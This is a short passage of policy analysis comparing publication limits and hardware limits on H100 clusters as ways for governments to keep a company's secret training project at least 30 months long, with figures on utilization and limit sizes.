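Publication limits and tighter hardware limits both let the company save money while keeping the secret project at least 30 months long. Publication limits fail if the kernel leaks or an AI agent rediscovers it. A tighter hardware limit would still work in both cases, but governments would have to find and monitor every cluster of 11 to 16 H100s.

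How far they would have to lower the limit depends on the safety margin they started with. A limit of 10 H100s would keep the secret run at 30 months, as in the table. A limit of 13 would restore the two years that Scher and colleagues calculated at 50% utilization. If they had assumed 75% utilization from the start, the limit would have been 10 or 11, and the new kernel would have required no change.
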